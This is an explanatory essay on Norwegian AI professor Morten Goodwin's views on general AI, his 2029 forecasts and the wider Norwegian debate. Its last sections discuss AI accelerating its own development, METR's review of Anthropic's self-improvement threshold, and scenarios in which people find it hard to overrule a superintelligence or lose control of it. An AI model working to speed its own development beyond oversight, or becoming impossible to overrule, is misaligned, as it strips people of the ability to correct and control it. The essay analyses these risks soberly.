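# Morten Goodwin's public views on general AI and when it might arrive

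## Who is Morten Goodwin, and what did he say about human-level AI before ChatGPT?

Morten Goodwin is a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Agder, on Norway's southern coast, and Norwegian journalists often ask him to explain the subject. He has discussed in interviews, podcasts and popular books whether machines could match people at everything people do. Researchers usually call such a machine artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Goodwin uses the Norwegian phrase *generell kunstig intelligens*, which translates as "general AI".

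Goodwin made his statements both before and after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It gave the public easy access to a machine that could write on almost any subject. Before then, someone explaining AI to a Norwegian audience had to use translation services, shopping recommendations, medical image analysis and game-playing programs as examples. Most of Goodwin's early statements concern what such systems could and could not do.

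### Research and public role

Goodwin took his master's degree at Agder in 2005 and a doctorate in computer science at Aalborg University in Denmark in 2011, according to a speaker's biography from the University of Oslo. An older staff profile from his employer, the University of Agder, covers his career up to about 2024. He was then deputy head of the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research and a part-time professor ("professor 2") at OsloMet, a university in Oslo. He was also a leading researcher at AI Experts, a company he had co-founded. He had published more than 200 peer-reviewed papers, and in 2023 he won the prize of NORA, the Norwegian research consortium for AI, for his work in the AI community, education and outreach.

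Goodwin mainly studies deep neural networks, programs with many layers of numbers that a computer adjusts using examples until the answers come out right. With Ole-Christoffer Granmo and other colleagues at Agder, he has also published on the Tsetlin machine, a learning method that makes decisions using short logical rules a person can read. He and his co-authors have trained networks to find wounds and lice on farmed salmon, outline brain tumours in scans, recognise stages of sleep from brain signals and predict crop yields on Norwegian farms. Each system does one job, and a network that finds lice on salmon cannot recognise sleep stages until someone trains it on new data. This work teaches a researcher a lot about how AI fails in practice, but none of the titles on his profile from 2021 to 2024 is about forecasting when general AI will arrive.

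Goodwin gives about 100 popular talks a year. According to his profile at Universitetet i Agder, they are meant to show the potential of AI and to demystify the field. These aims conflict a little, because a speaker who has both will tend to praise a new program and caution against overrating it in the same interview. Goodwin did this with a program called AlphaCode in 2022. A reader who takes only half of such an interview can make him out to be either an enthusiast or a sceptic.

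Goodwin has had public critics for some time, mostly over the use of AI and data. BigInsight's *Om når forskere går seg vill* (2019) records that in February 2019 Anders Løland of Norsk Regnesentral, a research institute for statistics and computing, objected to Goodwin's remark that he would buy data from China the next time he was offered it. A larger dispute followed Goodwin's *Håndbok i kunstig intelligens* ("Handbook of Artificial Intelligence"), which grew out of 11 columns in the higher-education newspaper Khrono. In *Problematisk håndbok i kunstig intelligens*, Holme and Espeland (2026) acknowledged that the book explains well how students and staff can use the tools, but argued that it has little about whether they should, and that its advice to upload published articles to commercial chatbots breaks Norwegian law. Goodwin replied in the same magazine, Forskerforum, with a piece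 whose title translates as "Showing what AI can do is not encouraging cheating".

A few months earlier, he had compared AI tools to a hammer. In Digi.no's *Det er greit å bruke KI* (2026), an article by a member of his university's staff, he said that we do not blame the hammer if a house turns out crooked because the carpenter used it wrongly.

### What he means by general AI

Goodwin set out his vocabulary in September 2026, in an interview about President Donald Trump's order that US officials write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a change Goodwin opposed. Rognsvåg (2026), in *Ut mot Trumps KI-omdøping*, written for the programmers' news site kode24, recorded three terms:

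- **Narrow AI** handles particular tasks, such as writing or recognising pictures.
- **General AI** is as good as people at everything people manage to do.
- **Superintelligence** is better and more intelligent than people at everything they master, including the making of new AI.

The description of narrow AI comes from a direct quotation. The other two come from a list that the journalist, Rognsvåg, introduced as Goodwin's definitions, so some of the wording may be the journalist's.

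The clause about making new AI implies an argument. A machine that is better than people at building AI can build a better successor than people could. That successor is even better at building AI, so it can repeat the step. Goodwin concluded that we could then quickly get more and better AI. He did not say how quickly, and he put "perhaps" before both general AI and superintelligence.

His standard for general AI is high. Read literally, "everything" includes manual work and childcare as well as mathematics, so a machine that outdid every scientist but could not care for a child would fall short. He also did not specify which people the machine must match. Matching an ordinary adult at everything is much easier than matching the best specialist in each trade, so two forecasters who accept his standard could still give dates years apart because they have different people in mind.

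In the same article, Rognsvåg presented Goodwin's definition as agreeing with that of Teknologirådet, the Norwegian Board of Technology, whose glossary defines superintelligence as machine intelligence that surpasses human intelligence in all *or most* areas. The two are broadly similar, but the board's definition could include a machine that is still worse than people at a few things, while Goodwin's would exclude it.

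Goodwin counts writing as a single task. One could fairly object that a program that drafts speeches, translates novels and explains tax rules no longer belongs in the same class as one that finds lice on salmon. He did say that intelligence comes in degrees, but he has no name for a system that does many things well and some badly. Read strictly, his scale classes such a system as narrow until it can do everything.

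All three definitions describe what a machine can do. None of them mentions consciousness or sets requirements for how the machine works inside. This matters for his earlier statements because his publisher's marketing text for his first popular book on the subject has a good deal about consciousness but doesn't mention general AI.

### The myth of the machines

That book, *AI. Myten om maskinene* ("AI. The Myth of the Machines"), came out in the autumn of 2020, according to the University of Oslo biography, about two years before ChatGPT. The sales text on Humanist forlag's page for the book opens with the familiar prophecies that robots will soon replace all of us at work and that autonomous weapons beyond our control will wipe us out. The publisher writes that most of this is, fortunately, invention.

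The text then describes what AI could already do in 2020, which was to predict what customers would buy before they had decided, help people find a partner, discover new kinds of antibiotics and work as a psychologist. It also describes failures in which courtroom algorithms judged African Americans more harshly than other people, chatbots praised Nazism, and self-driving cars mistook human beings for plastic bags. All of these failures came from existing systems built for limited tasks. The publisher presented the book as shifting the emphasis from robot uprisings to faulty software already in use.

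The passage closest to the question of human-level AI comes at the end, under the heading of fantasies. According to Humanist forlag, nobody has any idea how AI could acquire any form of consciousness, show any sign of being alive, or have even a moral compass.

This text is unsigned, and publishers often write such copy themselves, so it is weak evidence of Goodwin's own phrasing but decent evidence of how he and the publisher wanted the book to appear to buyers. Its claims are also more modest than they first sound. It dismisses a prophecy that mass unemployment will come *soon*, and "most" leaves room for some of it to be true, so a reader who expected machines to take over most work in 2050 could accept every sentence.

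The remark on consciousness has a similar limit, since it describes what people knew in 2020. Going from "nobody knows how" to "it will not happen for a long time" assumes that engineers must understand an ability before they can build it. That is true of bridges but much less true of deep learning, where engineers choose a network and a training method and then discover what the network has learned. Programs came to translate and recognise faces without anyone being able to write down the rules they follow. Consciousness may be different, because there is no agreed test for it, whereas anyone can check a translation. Still, not knowing how something works is a poor basis for predicting when it will be built.

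Goodwin returned to the subject of consciousness in 2021 with a talk titled "The Secret To Making Artificial Consciousness". It was one of four short talks at a public evening that the University of Oslo announced, which also included a panel. According to the accompanying blurb, nobody has a clue how to make artificial consciousness, so the title could refer to a serious proposal or be a joke about the lack of one. The other speakers were Inga Strümke, a physicist turned AI researcher, the philosopher Einar Duenger Bøhn and the AI professor Keith Downing. The panel's questions included whether a generally intelligent machine would be conscious, or a conscious machine generally intelligent.

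### Teaching the distinction

In August 2021 Goodwin recorded a series of introductory lectures for LØRN, a Norwegian podcast and learning platform, in conversation with its founder, Silvija Seres. The notes to the first episode, *Rise of AI/KI, lecture 1 introduction*, list "General AI and Narrow AI" as one of four topics, alongside a five-minute history of the field and a promise to debunk myths. He was teaching the distinction to beginners more than a year before ChatGPT. The notes don't define the terms, so it is less certain that he drew the line exactly where he did in 2026.

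The rest of the series was practical. LØRN's *Rise of AI/KI, lecture 2 examples* covered his favourite applications, games, the uses of AI in the pandemic, the human touch versus AI, and whether it was too late to stop the technology's negative effects. LØRN's *Rise of AI/KI, lecture 3 tools* covered advice to start-up companies, the value of entering AI competitions, and the rapid growth of the field.

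The notes to all three episodes open with the same advice, in slightly varying words: "You have to understand the data concerning your problem." This is sound advice for narrow AI, where somebody gathers data about a problem and trains a system to solve it. It would be much less useful for a general AI, which by Goodwin's later definition would have to cope with problems that nobody had prepared for it.

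### AlphaCode

Goodwin's most specific comments from these years concern computer programming. In February 2022, Google's AI company DeepMind presented AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for the kind of puzzle set in programming contests, where contestants read a description of a task and must write code that gives the right answers. Goodwin discussed the system in *Artificial intelligence as software developer*, an article by the University of Agder, which paid to place it on the news site Science Norway. The article quotes him directly and at some length, so it is better evidence of his own views than a blurb or a list of podcast topics.

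He compared AlphaCode, which turns a description of a task into program code, to Google Translate, which turns Norwegian into English. The comparison is apt for laypeople because both systems use neural networks to convert one string of symbols into another. It also makes the achievement look more modest, because a translator works from a finished text, while a software developer spends much of the day finding out what the customer needs and which parts of the problem matter.

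According to the University of Agder article, AlphaCode ranked above 41 per cent of the human participants in simulated contests, well ahead of any earlier program. Goodwin said he was impressed and put the system on a par with other striking algorithms of the time, but he named two weaknesses. First, AlphaCode managed little more than a few hundred lines, while most real programs run to thousands, and its longer efforts became "comically awkward and ridiculously bad". Second, it made thousands of attempts before one of them worked, whereas a human programmer works through a problem systematically. This reminded him of the infinitely many monkeys who will sooner or later type Ibsen's collected works.

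The point about length was good because it gave a measurable limit for testing later systems. The comparison with monkeys is less fair to AlphaCode. A monkey typing 100 characters on a 30-key keyboard could produce 30 to the power of 100 different strings, a number with 148 digits. Even billions of random attempts would almost certainly never produce a working program of that length. A system that needs only thousands has already learned most of what separates working code from nonsense, and the many attempts make up for what it hasn't learned.

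Goodwin said that "there is still a long way to go before the algorithms outperform humans." AlphaCode already outperformed two in five contestants, so he must have meant stronger programmers, or the whole of a developer's job. He did not say how many years it would take.

### Consciousness, narrowness and distance

Popular discussion often conflates three claims: that machines lack consciousness, that present systems are narrow, and that human-level ability is far off. None of them implies another. A machine could match people at every task without experiencing anything, and Goodwin's definition would still count it as general AI. The narrowness of the systems in use in a given year also doesn't determine how soon broader ones will follow, because that depends on the speed of progress.

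Goodwin's handbook gives a later example of how easily claims about intelligence and consciousness are confused. He wrote that the intelligence arising in ChatGPT is just as real as the intelligence arising in you and me. Holme and Espeland called this so oversimplified that it bordered on untrue, and pointed out that ChatGPT has no inner life, feelings or consciousness. But the sentence they quoted is about intelligence, and someone who thinks of intelligence as the ability to solve problems can accept it and still agree with them about feelings. Their stronger complaint is that he asserted it without argument.

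Of the three claims, the one that present systems are narrow has the best support in Goodwin's own words from before November 2022. He described AlphaCode's limits in detail, and he taught the difference between narrow and general AI in 2021. The claim about consciousness rests on Humanist forlag's sales text, where it is the cautious claim that nobody knows how a machine could become conscious.

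One direct quotation from Goodwin, his remark about AlphaCode, supports the claim that human-level ability was far off, and it concerned programming. The book's blurb offers some further support by mocking the idea that robots will soon take every job, though he may not have written it. It is reasonable to infer that in 2020 and 2022 he did not expect general AI within a few years. The blurb, the lecture notes and the AlphaCode interview give no year for its arrival, and he made his forecasts for 2029 only after ChatGPT.

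## What has he predicted since ChatGPT, and how are the predictions faring?

In 2023, Goodwin spoke to about 300 people from Norwegian IT companies and IT departments about why AI was advancing so fast. *Facing the AI Challenges head-on* (2023), an account by Cegal, the IT company that hosted the meeting, attributes AI's sudden spread to better hardware, more data, falling costs and growing public acceptance. That list came from ChatGPT, so it should not count as Goodwin's explanation. Goodwin himself showed slides on how quickly the models had grown.

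The number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, gives a rough idea of a language model's size. According to Cegal, the slides showed this number rising from about 100 million in Google's BERT in 2018 to 1.5 billion in OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. Cegal's next figure, 100 trillion for GPT-4, is unreliable. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size when it released the model, and the figure had already circulated as a rumour. The same passage credits Elon Musk with releasing GPT-1, so the error may be Cegal's.

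Growth in size helps explain why the programs got better at writing, but it explains their sudden popularity less well. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, yet most people never heard of it. ChatGPT added training in how to answer requests and a free web page where anyone could type them.

Goodwin told the same audience that programmers suddenly had many tools for working faster and better. He showed them a Space Invaders game that a journalist with no coding skills had made by prompting GPT. He also warned that language models have no built-in morals and invent references. "AI works marvelously well, but we also lose some control over the technology," he said. In November he discussed AI's dangers and opportunities again on a podcast panel, Einevoll's *Om farer og muligheter med kunstig intelligens* (2023).

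### Ten forecasts for 2029

In January 2024, Goodwin and Per-Arne Andersen, an associate professor, made ten predictions about the world in 2029 on the Norwegian podcast "Game Over?". The University of Agder's communication staff wrote these up in *Researchers predict 10 ways artificial intelligence will shape the coming years*, which the university paid to place on Science Norway. The article attributes some claims to both researchers, including that China will lead the military race and that software development will disappear as a job within a few years. The table shows the claims each made individually.

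| Subject | Goodwin | Andersen |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Countries will answer each other's AI weapons, such as drone swarms, with worse ones | AI will make far better strategic decisions than people |
| Entertainment | AI-made films, music, books and games will be the new standard | – |
| Education | Exams will be gone; universities will survive in another form | – |
| Politics | AI can help politicians decide on anything from bike paths to hospitals | – |
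| Work | People confuse earning money with finding meaning | Many people will protest against AI |
| Coding | It will be "a thing of the past" | – |
| Health | AI research against ageing will gain prominence | – |
| Space | AI robots, physical or virtual, will explore, with Elon Musk at the forefront | – |
| General AI | Not by 2029, but an unexpected breakthrough will bring it closer (paraphrase) | Not by 2029, but perhaps a "Frankenstein AI" that combines many kinds |
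| Assistants | – | Phones or robots will anticipate what people want |

The article gives the deadline both as "2029" and as "five years", so it falls between January 2029 and the end of that year. A little over two years remain until the earlier date.

Several of Goodwin's forecasts are too vague to be proved wrong. "AI robots will explore space" was already true when he said it, at least in a weak sense, because rovers on Mars were steering themselves around rocks before 2024. He didn't say how prominent research on ageing must become, and he gave no threshold for the weapons forecast. That forecast is darker than the marketing text for his 2020 book, which listed the idea that autonomous weapons would wipe us out among popular prophecies that were mostly invention. He could hold both views, since a swarm that causes "significant destruction" falls well short of wiping us out.

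Goodwin said that AI could advise politicians "instead of convening committees". The Norwegian government has since convened a committee on AI in higher education. *Kritisk å få opp KI-kompetansen blant ansatte i universitetene* (Bergflødt, 2026) reports that the government appointed the members in March 2025 and received their report on 6 November 2026. The chair, the physicist Anders Malthe-Sørenssen, told the press that the very fast development of AI during those 20 months had made the work difficult. This gives some support to Goodwin's impatience with committees, but it doesn't show whether AI would have given better advice.

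### Coding

In a direct quotation, Goodwin predicts that coding will become a thing of the past because people will instruct programs to write the code for them. The article also paraphrases both researchers as making a stronger prediction, that the job will disappear. People could stop writing code by hand without the job disappearing, since somebody must still decide what to build and check that it works. Goodwin allowed for this when he said that "purchasing competence" would matter more, because anyone who orders an app from an algorithm has to understand what they want.

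By late 2026 the weak version is well on its way to coming true. Tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code write code from instructions in ordinary language, run it and correct mistakes. They can work inside programs of many thousands of lines, whereas AlphaCode broke down after a few hundred. A course page at the University of Agder (UiA) lists a lesson on "vibe coding", building software by describing it to an AI, as new in September 2025, with the promise that everyone can build applications. The journalist's Space Invaders game from 2023 was an early example of this.

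The strong version has less support. In Norway, people who train and employ developers still plan for the profession to continue. Rognsvåg (2026), in *De som virkelig får til KI, jobber først tregere*, reported preliminary findings from the research institute Sintef and the IT company Knowit that developers who succeed with AI work more slowly at first and need time to learn the tools together. Eliassen (2026), in *Utvikleren i 2031*, covered a lecturer in informatics at UiT, the university in Tromsø, who wants universities to rethink how they teach students who will start work in 2031, two years after Goodwin's deadline. That proposal seems to assume there will still be work for developers then. Løkhammer (2026), in *Mener utviklere må utdannes mer nå enn før*, argued that developers need more training in the craft than before, and feared a generation who promise more than they can deliver.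 This last view is one manager's opinion, and universities can be wrong about the labour market, so the Norwegian material mostly shows what people expect.

### Exams

"I don't think exams will exist in five years," Goodwin said in the podcast. Forskerforum's *Vil forby KI-sensur* reported that students all over Norway were taking their autumn exams at computers in November 2026. The five years are not up, but the latest official advice, now out for consultation, makes the forecast look less likely to come true.

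Malthe-Sørenssen's committee advised universities to make more use of *skoleeksamen*, the exam that students sit under supervision, and to phase out short home exams. In September, Lindahl (2026) had already asked in *KI i høyere utdanning*, a podcast on the news site forskning.no, whether to ban home exams at once, now that AI could write texts, explain the syllabus and increasingly solve tasks at student level. Goodwin was right that AI would cause problems for exams, and one kind may be gone by 2029. But so far he has misjudged the response. The committee wants to keep AI out of the exam room, and it also opposes using AI to grade the answers, even as support for human examiners. Two researchers at the University of Oslo, Stefan Schauber and Gunnar Rye Bergersen, disagree on the last point and think AI could even out differences between examiners.

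Goodwin had asked why we should test something that AI does better than us. The obvious reply is that exams are meant to show what students have learned, even if a machine could give better answers. Schools kept testing arithmetic after the pocket calculator for the same reason. His argument works only if people will no longer need the ability at all, which is doubtful for many subjects. Nurses, for example, need to be able to judge a dose themselves to notice when a chatbot gets it wrong.

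His more recent advice assumes that students will still take exams. Holme and Espeland, who criticized his handbook, quote a passage in which he suggests that a student could upload a textbook to ChatGPT a few weeks before the exam to improve. In May 2026 he warned that universities' methods against AI cheating were already outdated, according to MojaNorwegia's *A New Era of Cheating at Universities* (2026). One could read the warning as a reason exams must eventually collapse, but the committee drew the opposite conclusion from the same problem.

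He had also predicted that primary and secondary schools would survive and take in new technology. Their survival was a safe prediction, and they have survived. By August 2026, however, the government was recommending removing AI from schools, and Goodwin was sceptical. In his university's article, which Digi.no carried, he pointed out that Google's search engine and Word now contain AI, and asked where pupils should learn to use it if they don't learn it at school.

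### Entertainment

Goodwin forecast that AI-made films, music, books and games will be "the new standard". Whether that comes true depends on what counts as AI-made. If using AI at any stage counts, even for a spelling check or a background image, the forecast could come true without most of the audience noticing. If AI has to produce the whole work, it would have to make most new films and novels by 2029, and there is little sign of that in Norwegian publishing.

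A quarrel in the autumn of 2026 suggests that writing books with AI is not yet standard practice. *Maner til forsiktighet* (Larsen and Kifle, 2026), an article in the newspaper Klassekampen, reported that an AI detector had flagged 78 per cent of *Trump og filosofene* ("Trump and the Philosophers"). Such detectors make mistakes, so the figure does not prove who wrote the book. It is also only one book, and hardly light entertainment. But readers do not attack an author for following standard practice, and the criticism was strong enough for the editor Audun Lindholm to call for a more open debate. Lindholm also thought it futile to reject AI completely.

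Goodwin backed his forecast by saying that unions could make demands, but that the typographers' unions of the 1980s were strong too, and their strength became irrelevant once computers and printers arrived. The comparison works for jobs the audience never sees, since a novel was the same whoever typeset it. But it matters who wrote the text, at least for some kinds of writing, and by 2026 Goodwin himself made that distinction. He and his colleague Elisabeth Asser gave a red light to letting AI write the first draft of a personal speech, and considered opinion pieces the worst case. "If the language model writes it for you, it is no longer your opinion," he said. A thriller or a pop song may not need a sincere author in this way, so the forecast could still prove more accurate for them than for other kinds of writing.

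### Pace, and the word "superintelligence"

Goodwin's handbook grew out of a series of Khrono columns titled *KI-skole* ("AI school"). The UiA course page dates the first six parts to January through March 2025. When the series resumed, Khrono wrote that "even" AI professor Morten Goodwin was overwhelmed by how fast AI had developed in the past year. The date of that announcement is uncertain, but a news aggregator carried it by 10 May 2026. "Overwhelmed" is the newspaper's word. It suggests that progress had outrun his expectations, but it doesn't show which developments surprised him or whether he changed any forecast.

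In late September 2026, kode24 interviewed Goodwin about President Trump's renaming of AI as "superintelligence", or SI. Trump had complained that the word "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. Goodwin said that we do not have superintelligence today, at least not in the sense AI researchers use the word, and that calling AI super does not make it more intelligent. He said that general AI and then superintelligence would perhaps come, but gave no year for either.

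His main objection was that, in the worst case, the new name could lead people to work on the wrong problems. He listed biased models, copyright, "AI slop" (mass-produced, low-quality AI content) and job losses as problems society faces now or soon will, and said a superintelligent machine would bring quite different ones. The worry is reasonable, since an official who believes that superintelligence has arrived may see little point in checking a recruitment program for bias. But Goodwin offered no evidence that a change of name has such an effect, and a government can prepare for both kinds of problem. How much effort to spend on the problems of superintelligence depends on how soon they might come, which he did not address.

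In a news interview, he also described superintelligence (SI) more loosely than his own definition allows. He said that AI is what we know from ChatGPT and from image recognition on Instagram, while SI is "robots that take over the world", and that we are nowhere near that. By his definition, a machine is superintelligent if it outperforms people at everything. Such a machine might still obey people, and a machine might take over without outperforming people at tasks such as childcare. His vivid description makes superintelligence sound further from present software than a definition based on ability would.

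### Is present AI still narrow?

In the same interview, Goodwin called the AI of the time narrow, which was a fair description in 2022 but fits the best models of late 2026 poorly.

In July 2025, for example, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. That score was enough for a gold medal. Goodwin might answer that contest mathematics is just another particular task.

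That answer fits each ability on its own, but the same chatbot can now write, program, solve math problems and interpret pictures, so it is no longer narrow in any ordinary sense.

It is not general in Goodwin's sense either, because "everything" includes physical work, and no robot can yet walk into a stranger's kitchen and cook dinner as reliably as an ordinary adult. By that standard his January 2024 forecast is holding, and the gap in physical skill is a good reason to expect it to hold a while longer. Nobody can confirm the forecast until its deadline passes, though a machine that convincingly met the standard could refute it before then.

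However, the verdict depends on how general AI is defined. The University of Agder article from 2024 describes it as the ability to master "multiple tasks" as well as people do. That is much less than mastering every task, and a strict reader could say that the models of 2026 already do it, in which case the forecast has failed. The description is the article's and not a quotation from Goodwin, so it is fairer to judge him by the definition he gave kode24. Even so, a listener who took the 2024 wording literally and heard "not by 2029" would have been poorly prepared for 2026.

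The second half of the forecast, that an unexpected breakthrough would bring general AI closer, can hardly be wrong. AI has moved closer to general AI on almost any measure since January 2024. Goodwin did not say what the breakthrough would be or who had to find it unexpected, so no particular result can count for or against him.

### What changed after language models

Goodwin's statements about programming changed most clearly. In February 2022 he thought there was a long way to go before algorithms outperformed people. In 2023 he described AI as a set of tools that would help programmers, and by January 2024 he predicted that coding had five years left. He is not known to have set a date like that before ChatGPT. Control also became a more prominent theme. In 2023 he spoke of losing some of it, and in the description of his book *The Technological Human* (2026), the publisher writes that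 our control is gradually slipping, though the phrase may not be his.

His view of general AI has changed much less. He still distinguishes it sharply from the systems in use and still considers its arrival uncertain. His bolder forecasts were about exams, jobs and entertainment, and those are not faring well. In each case he expected institutions to change soon after the software became good enough. The software did improve quickly, but the Norwegian committee responded by recommending more supervised exams.

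## How do his views compare with others in the Norwegian debate?

Goodwin thinks general AI may come, but not by 2029, and he worries that talk of superintelligence will distract people from problems AI already causes. Others in the Norwegian debate take different positions on all three points. Some disagree with him less than their headlines suggest, because they use words such as "think" and "intelligent" to mean different things.

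### Can machines match people at all?

In 2023 Bjørnar Tessem, a professor at the University of Bergen, complained in the business newspaper Dagens Næringsliv that serious researchers were describing AI as if it were human. One of his examples was the title of Inga Strümke's new book, *Maskiner som tenker* ("Machines That Think"). He answered it in the title of the English version of his piece, *Machines Don't Think, They Compute*.

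His argument starts from how ChatGPT works. It runs on computers that do arithmetic, compare values and jump between instructions. It uses statistical probabilities to calculate one word at a time from the words before it. People plan a sentence, perhaps several, before they speak, whereas ChatGPT's argument doesn't exist anywhere in the system until the program has calculated the text. Tessem added that neurons exist physically at all times and that evolution shaped them for survival, while a program's calculations are fleeting and engineers define its goals.

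Part of this description is out of date. In 2025 Anthropic, the American company behind the chatbot Claude, reported that one of its models chose a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it, so a program that produces one word at a time can still plan ahead. Tessem could rightly reply that this planning is also computation. But if everything a computer does counts as mere computing, no performance could show that it thinks, and the argument doesn't help us predict which tasks it will manage, since chess programs only compute and still beat every human player.

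In his one argument about ability, Tessem expected growth in AI to slow gradually because transistors can only become so small, energy is limited, and there are limits to what anyone can compute. Such limits exist, but he didn't show that they lie below human ability. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is at least physically possible with little energy.

Researchers at SINTEF, a large Norwegian research institute, went further than Tessem and inferred a weakness from AI's lack of understanding. In SINTEF's *Artificial intelligence – fairy tale or nightmare?* (2023), research manager Signe Riemer-Sørensen said AI was bad at mathematics because it did not understand the rules and could only reproduce examples it had seen, so it kept making mistakes with three- and four-digit numbers. That was a fair account of the chatbots of the time. Two years later, language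 models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Either they had acquired some understanding or they did not need it, and in both cases it was wrong to infer that AI could not do mathematics because it did not understand the rules.

On 1 November 2023, SINTEF researchers argued in Aftenposten that ChatGPT's success gave a false impression of how far AI had come. The English version, *It's about time we looked into other aspects of AI*, describes language models as "stochastic parrots" that repeat variations on what they have heard. The researchers wanted systems that combine sensor data with the laws of physics, for example to predict when a hydropower turbine needs repair. That approach is still sensible for turbines, but their claim that language models would never meet the great challenges in health and climate was much bolder, and they supported it mainly with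 the same point that the models lack understanding.

The objection to using human words for machines has persisted despite the progress since then. Nord universitet's blog post *Viktigheten av presisjon i KI-debatten* (1 September 2026) argues that "understands", "thinks" and "wants" confuse more than they clarify, and that people now use "AI" for everything from spam filters to chatbots. Goodwin also dislikes careless labels, as his complaint about Trump's renaming of AI showed, but he calls the intelligence in ChatGPT real.

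Selmer Bringsjord, a visitor to the Norwegian debate, directs an AI and reasoning laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. His claim does concern ability. He said on 12 August 2024 at Arendalsuka, an annual political festival on Norway's southern coast, that people are much more intelligent than AI is today, "and more intelligent than AI will ever be". If he is right, general AI in Goodwin's sense is probably impossible. The notice from the organiser, Global Outlook, is headlined *AI will be smarter than humans*, which contradicts him, and it doesn't give his reasons.

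In his philosophical work, Bringsjord has argued that human minds process information in ways no ordinary computer can. If sound, this argument would bear on what machines can do, but it is a minority view. He would also have to show that ordinary work depends on this extra power, because a machine might lack it and still nurse patients or write software as well as people do.

Teknologirådet (the Norwegian Board of Technology) and NIM (Norway's human rights institution) separate consciousness from general AI more clearly. In a joint report, they note that experts do not regard consciousness as a precondition for general AI or superintelligence, and they leave it to a separate debate (Teknologirådet og NIM, 2025). Goodwin's view is similar, since he thinks general AI is possible and defines it by what a machine can do.

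### When might it happen?

The Norwegian research institute SINTEF has worked on AI for about fifty years. In a 2023 article, it says its researchers first thought that human-level AI would take "some years", and it concludes that there is still a long way to go.

Jørn Hokland, a psychologist and professor at NTNU, the technical university in Trondheim, gave a longer timeline in VG's weekend magazine on 12 March 2011. An excerpt in the Norwegian psychologists' journal, Hageberg's *Morderroboter* ("Killer Robots"), begins with the claim that your computer may be as intelligent as a human being in 20 years (2031). That sentence lacks the dash that Norwegian newspapers put before direct speech, so it may be VG's summary. In the quotations that follow, Hokland said he knew enough about brains and computers to know it was possible, and that the only obstacle was that nobody yet understood how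 the brain works.

His forecast has held up better than his reason for it. Deep learning took off about a year later, and engineers no longer had to understand an ability before they could build it. The forecast could come true without contradicting Goodwin, whose definition of general AI also covers physical work.

The December 2025 report from Teknologirådet (the Norwegian Board of Technology) and NIM describes a Norway with superintelligence in 2030. That date is one of the report's premises, not a forecast. Another premise is a technological race between the United States and China. The two institutions chose 2030 because it is close enough to make political action urgent and distant enough for large technical advances. The Board's English summary, *Superintelligence, power and human rights*, stresses that control matters even though nobody can guarantee that superintelligence will emerge.

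The four scenarios differ in who controls the technology:

- **Companies:** Norway buys superintelligent services from abroad. Hospital queues shrink, but the suppliers reveal little about how the systems reach their decisions.
- **States:** Norway spends part of its oil fund on a national superintelligence, and people find it harder and harder to overrule its recommendations.
- **Global institutions:** States cooperate on common rules, and superintelligence could strengthen human rights.
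- **Nobody:** An open system produces an antibiotic that saves millions of lives, and other people use the same model to make resistant bacteria.

The report takes its estimates from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Together, the researchers gave machines a 10 per cent chance of surpassing people by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, if development continued undisturbed. Teknologirådet and NIM describe the milestone as surpassing people in "most" types of task, but the survey question covered every possible task, which is close to Goodwin's standard. By that measure, his "not by 2029" was a mainstream view. But the researchers answered in 2023, and the best models have improved a great deal since then.

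Kristian Wold, a university lecturer at OsloMet and a senior specialist at the organisation Tryggere KI ("Safer AI"), thinks the pace of AI development has changed. In an op-ed in *Trygg KI* on 19 November, Wold (2026) wrote that Anthropic had set a threshold for how much AI may speed up its own development before the company considers it a safety risk. According to Wold, the company itself says AI has now crossed that threshold.

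Wold explains the mechanism by describing how an AI researcher thinks of a new technique, programs it, runs experiments and evaluates the results. If AI can do all of this alone, development could continue without people, which Wold thinks may happen soon. Goodwin's definition of superintelligence also includes making new AI. But Goodwin was describing a machine that does not exist, while Wold thinks systems that companies already use are beginning to do the whole process on their own.

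Wold supports his claim about the crossing itself with a link to Anthropic's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made before the company's planned stock market listing, so this part rests on his account of that document. Anthropic's public material supports the trend. *When AI builds itself*, from 2026, reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of that year, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since counting lines measures quantity over quality.

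Wold also cites METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Wold reported the estimate correctly and mentioned its large uncertainty. Outsiders will struggle to check it because, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

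Wold's headline, "The threshold is crossed", sounds more alarming than METR's assessment. In a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the researchers called it an "early warning threshold". They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Crossing it is therefore a reason for more caution and does not prove that a catastrophe is close. It also does not break any law by itself, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework.

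Even so, his main point still holds. Anyone who made a forecast in 2023 or early 2024 by projecting the earlier pace forward, as many forecasters do, has reason to reconsider the date. A doubling of speed on well-specified tasks still isn't enough to predict the year when a machine will be able to do everything, because no one knows how much it will help with robots or with work that is hard to specify. Goodwin's "not by 2029" sets only a lower limit on the date.

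### Which dangers deserve attention now?

Trond Runar Hagen, SINTEF's chief digital officer, took the calmest view. In the 2023 article, he tried to reassure people who feared that AI would dominate the human race and enslave us. He said that AI was currently our slave, "and long will this continue". His description of the present reasonably fits a chatbot that waits for questions, but the article gives no argument for his forecast. Goodwin was less reassuring that year when he told Norwegian IT companies that we lose some control over the technology.

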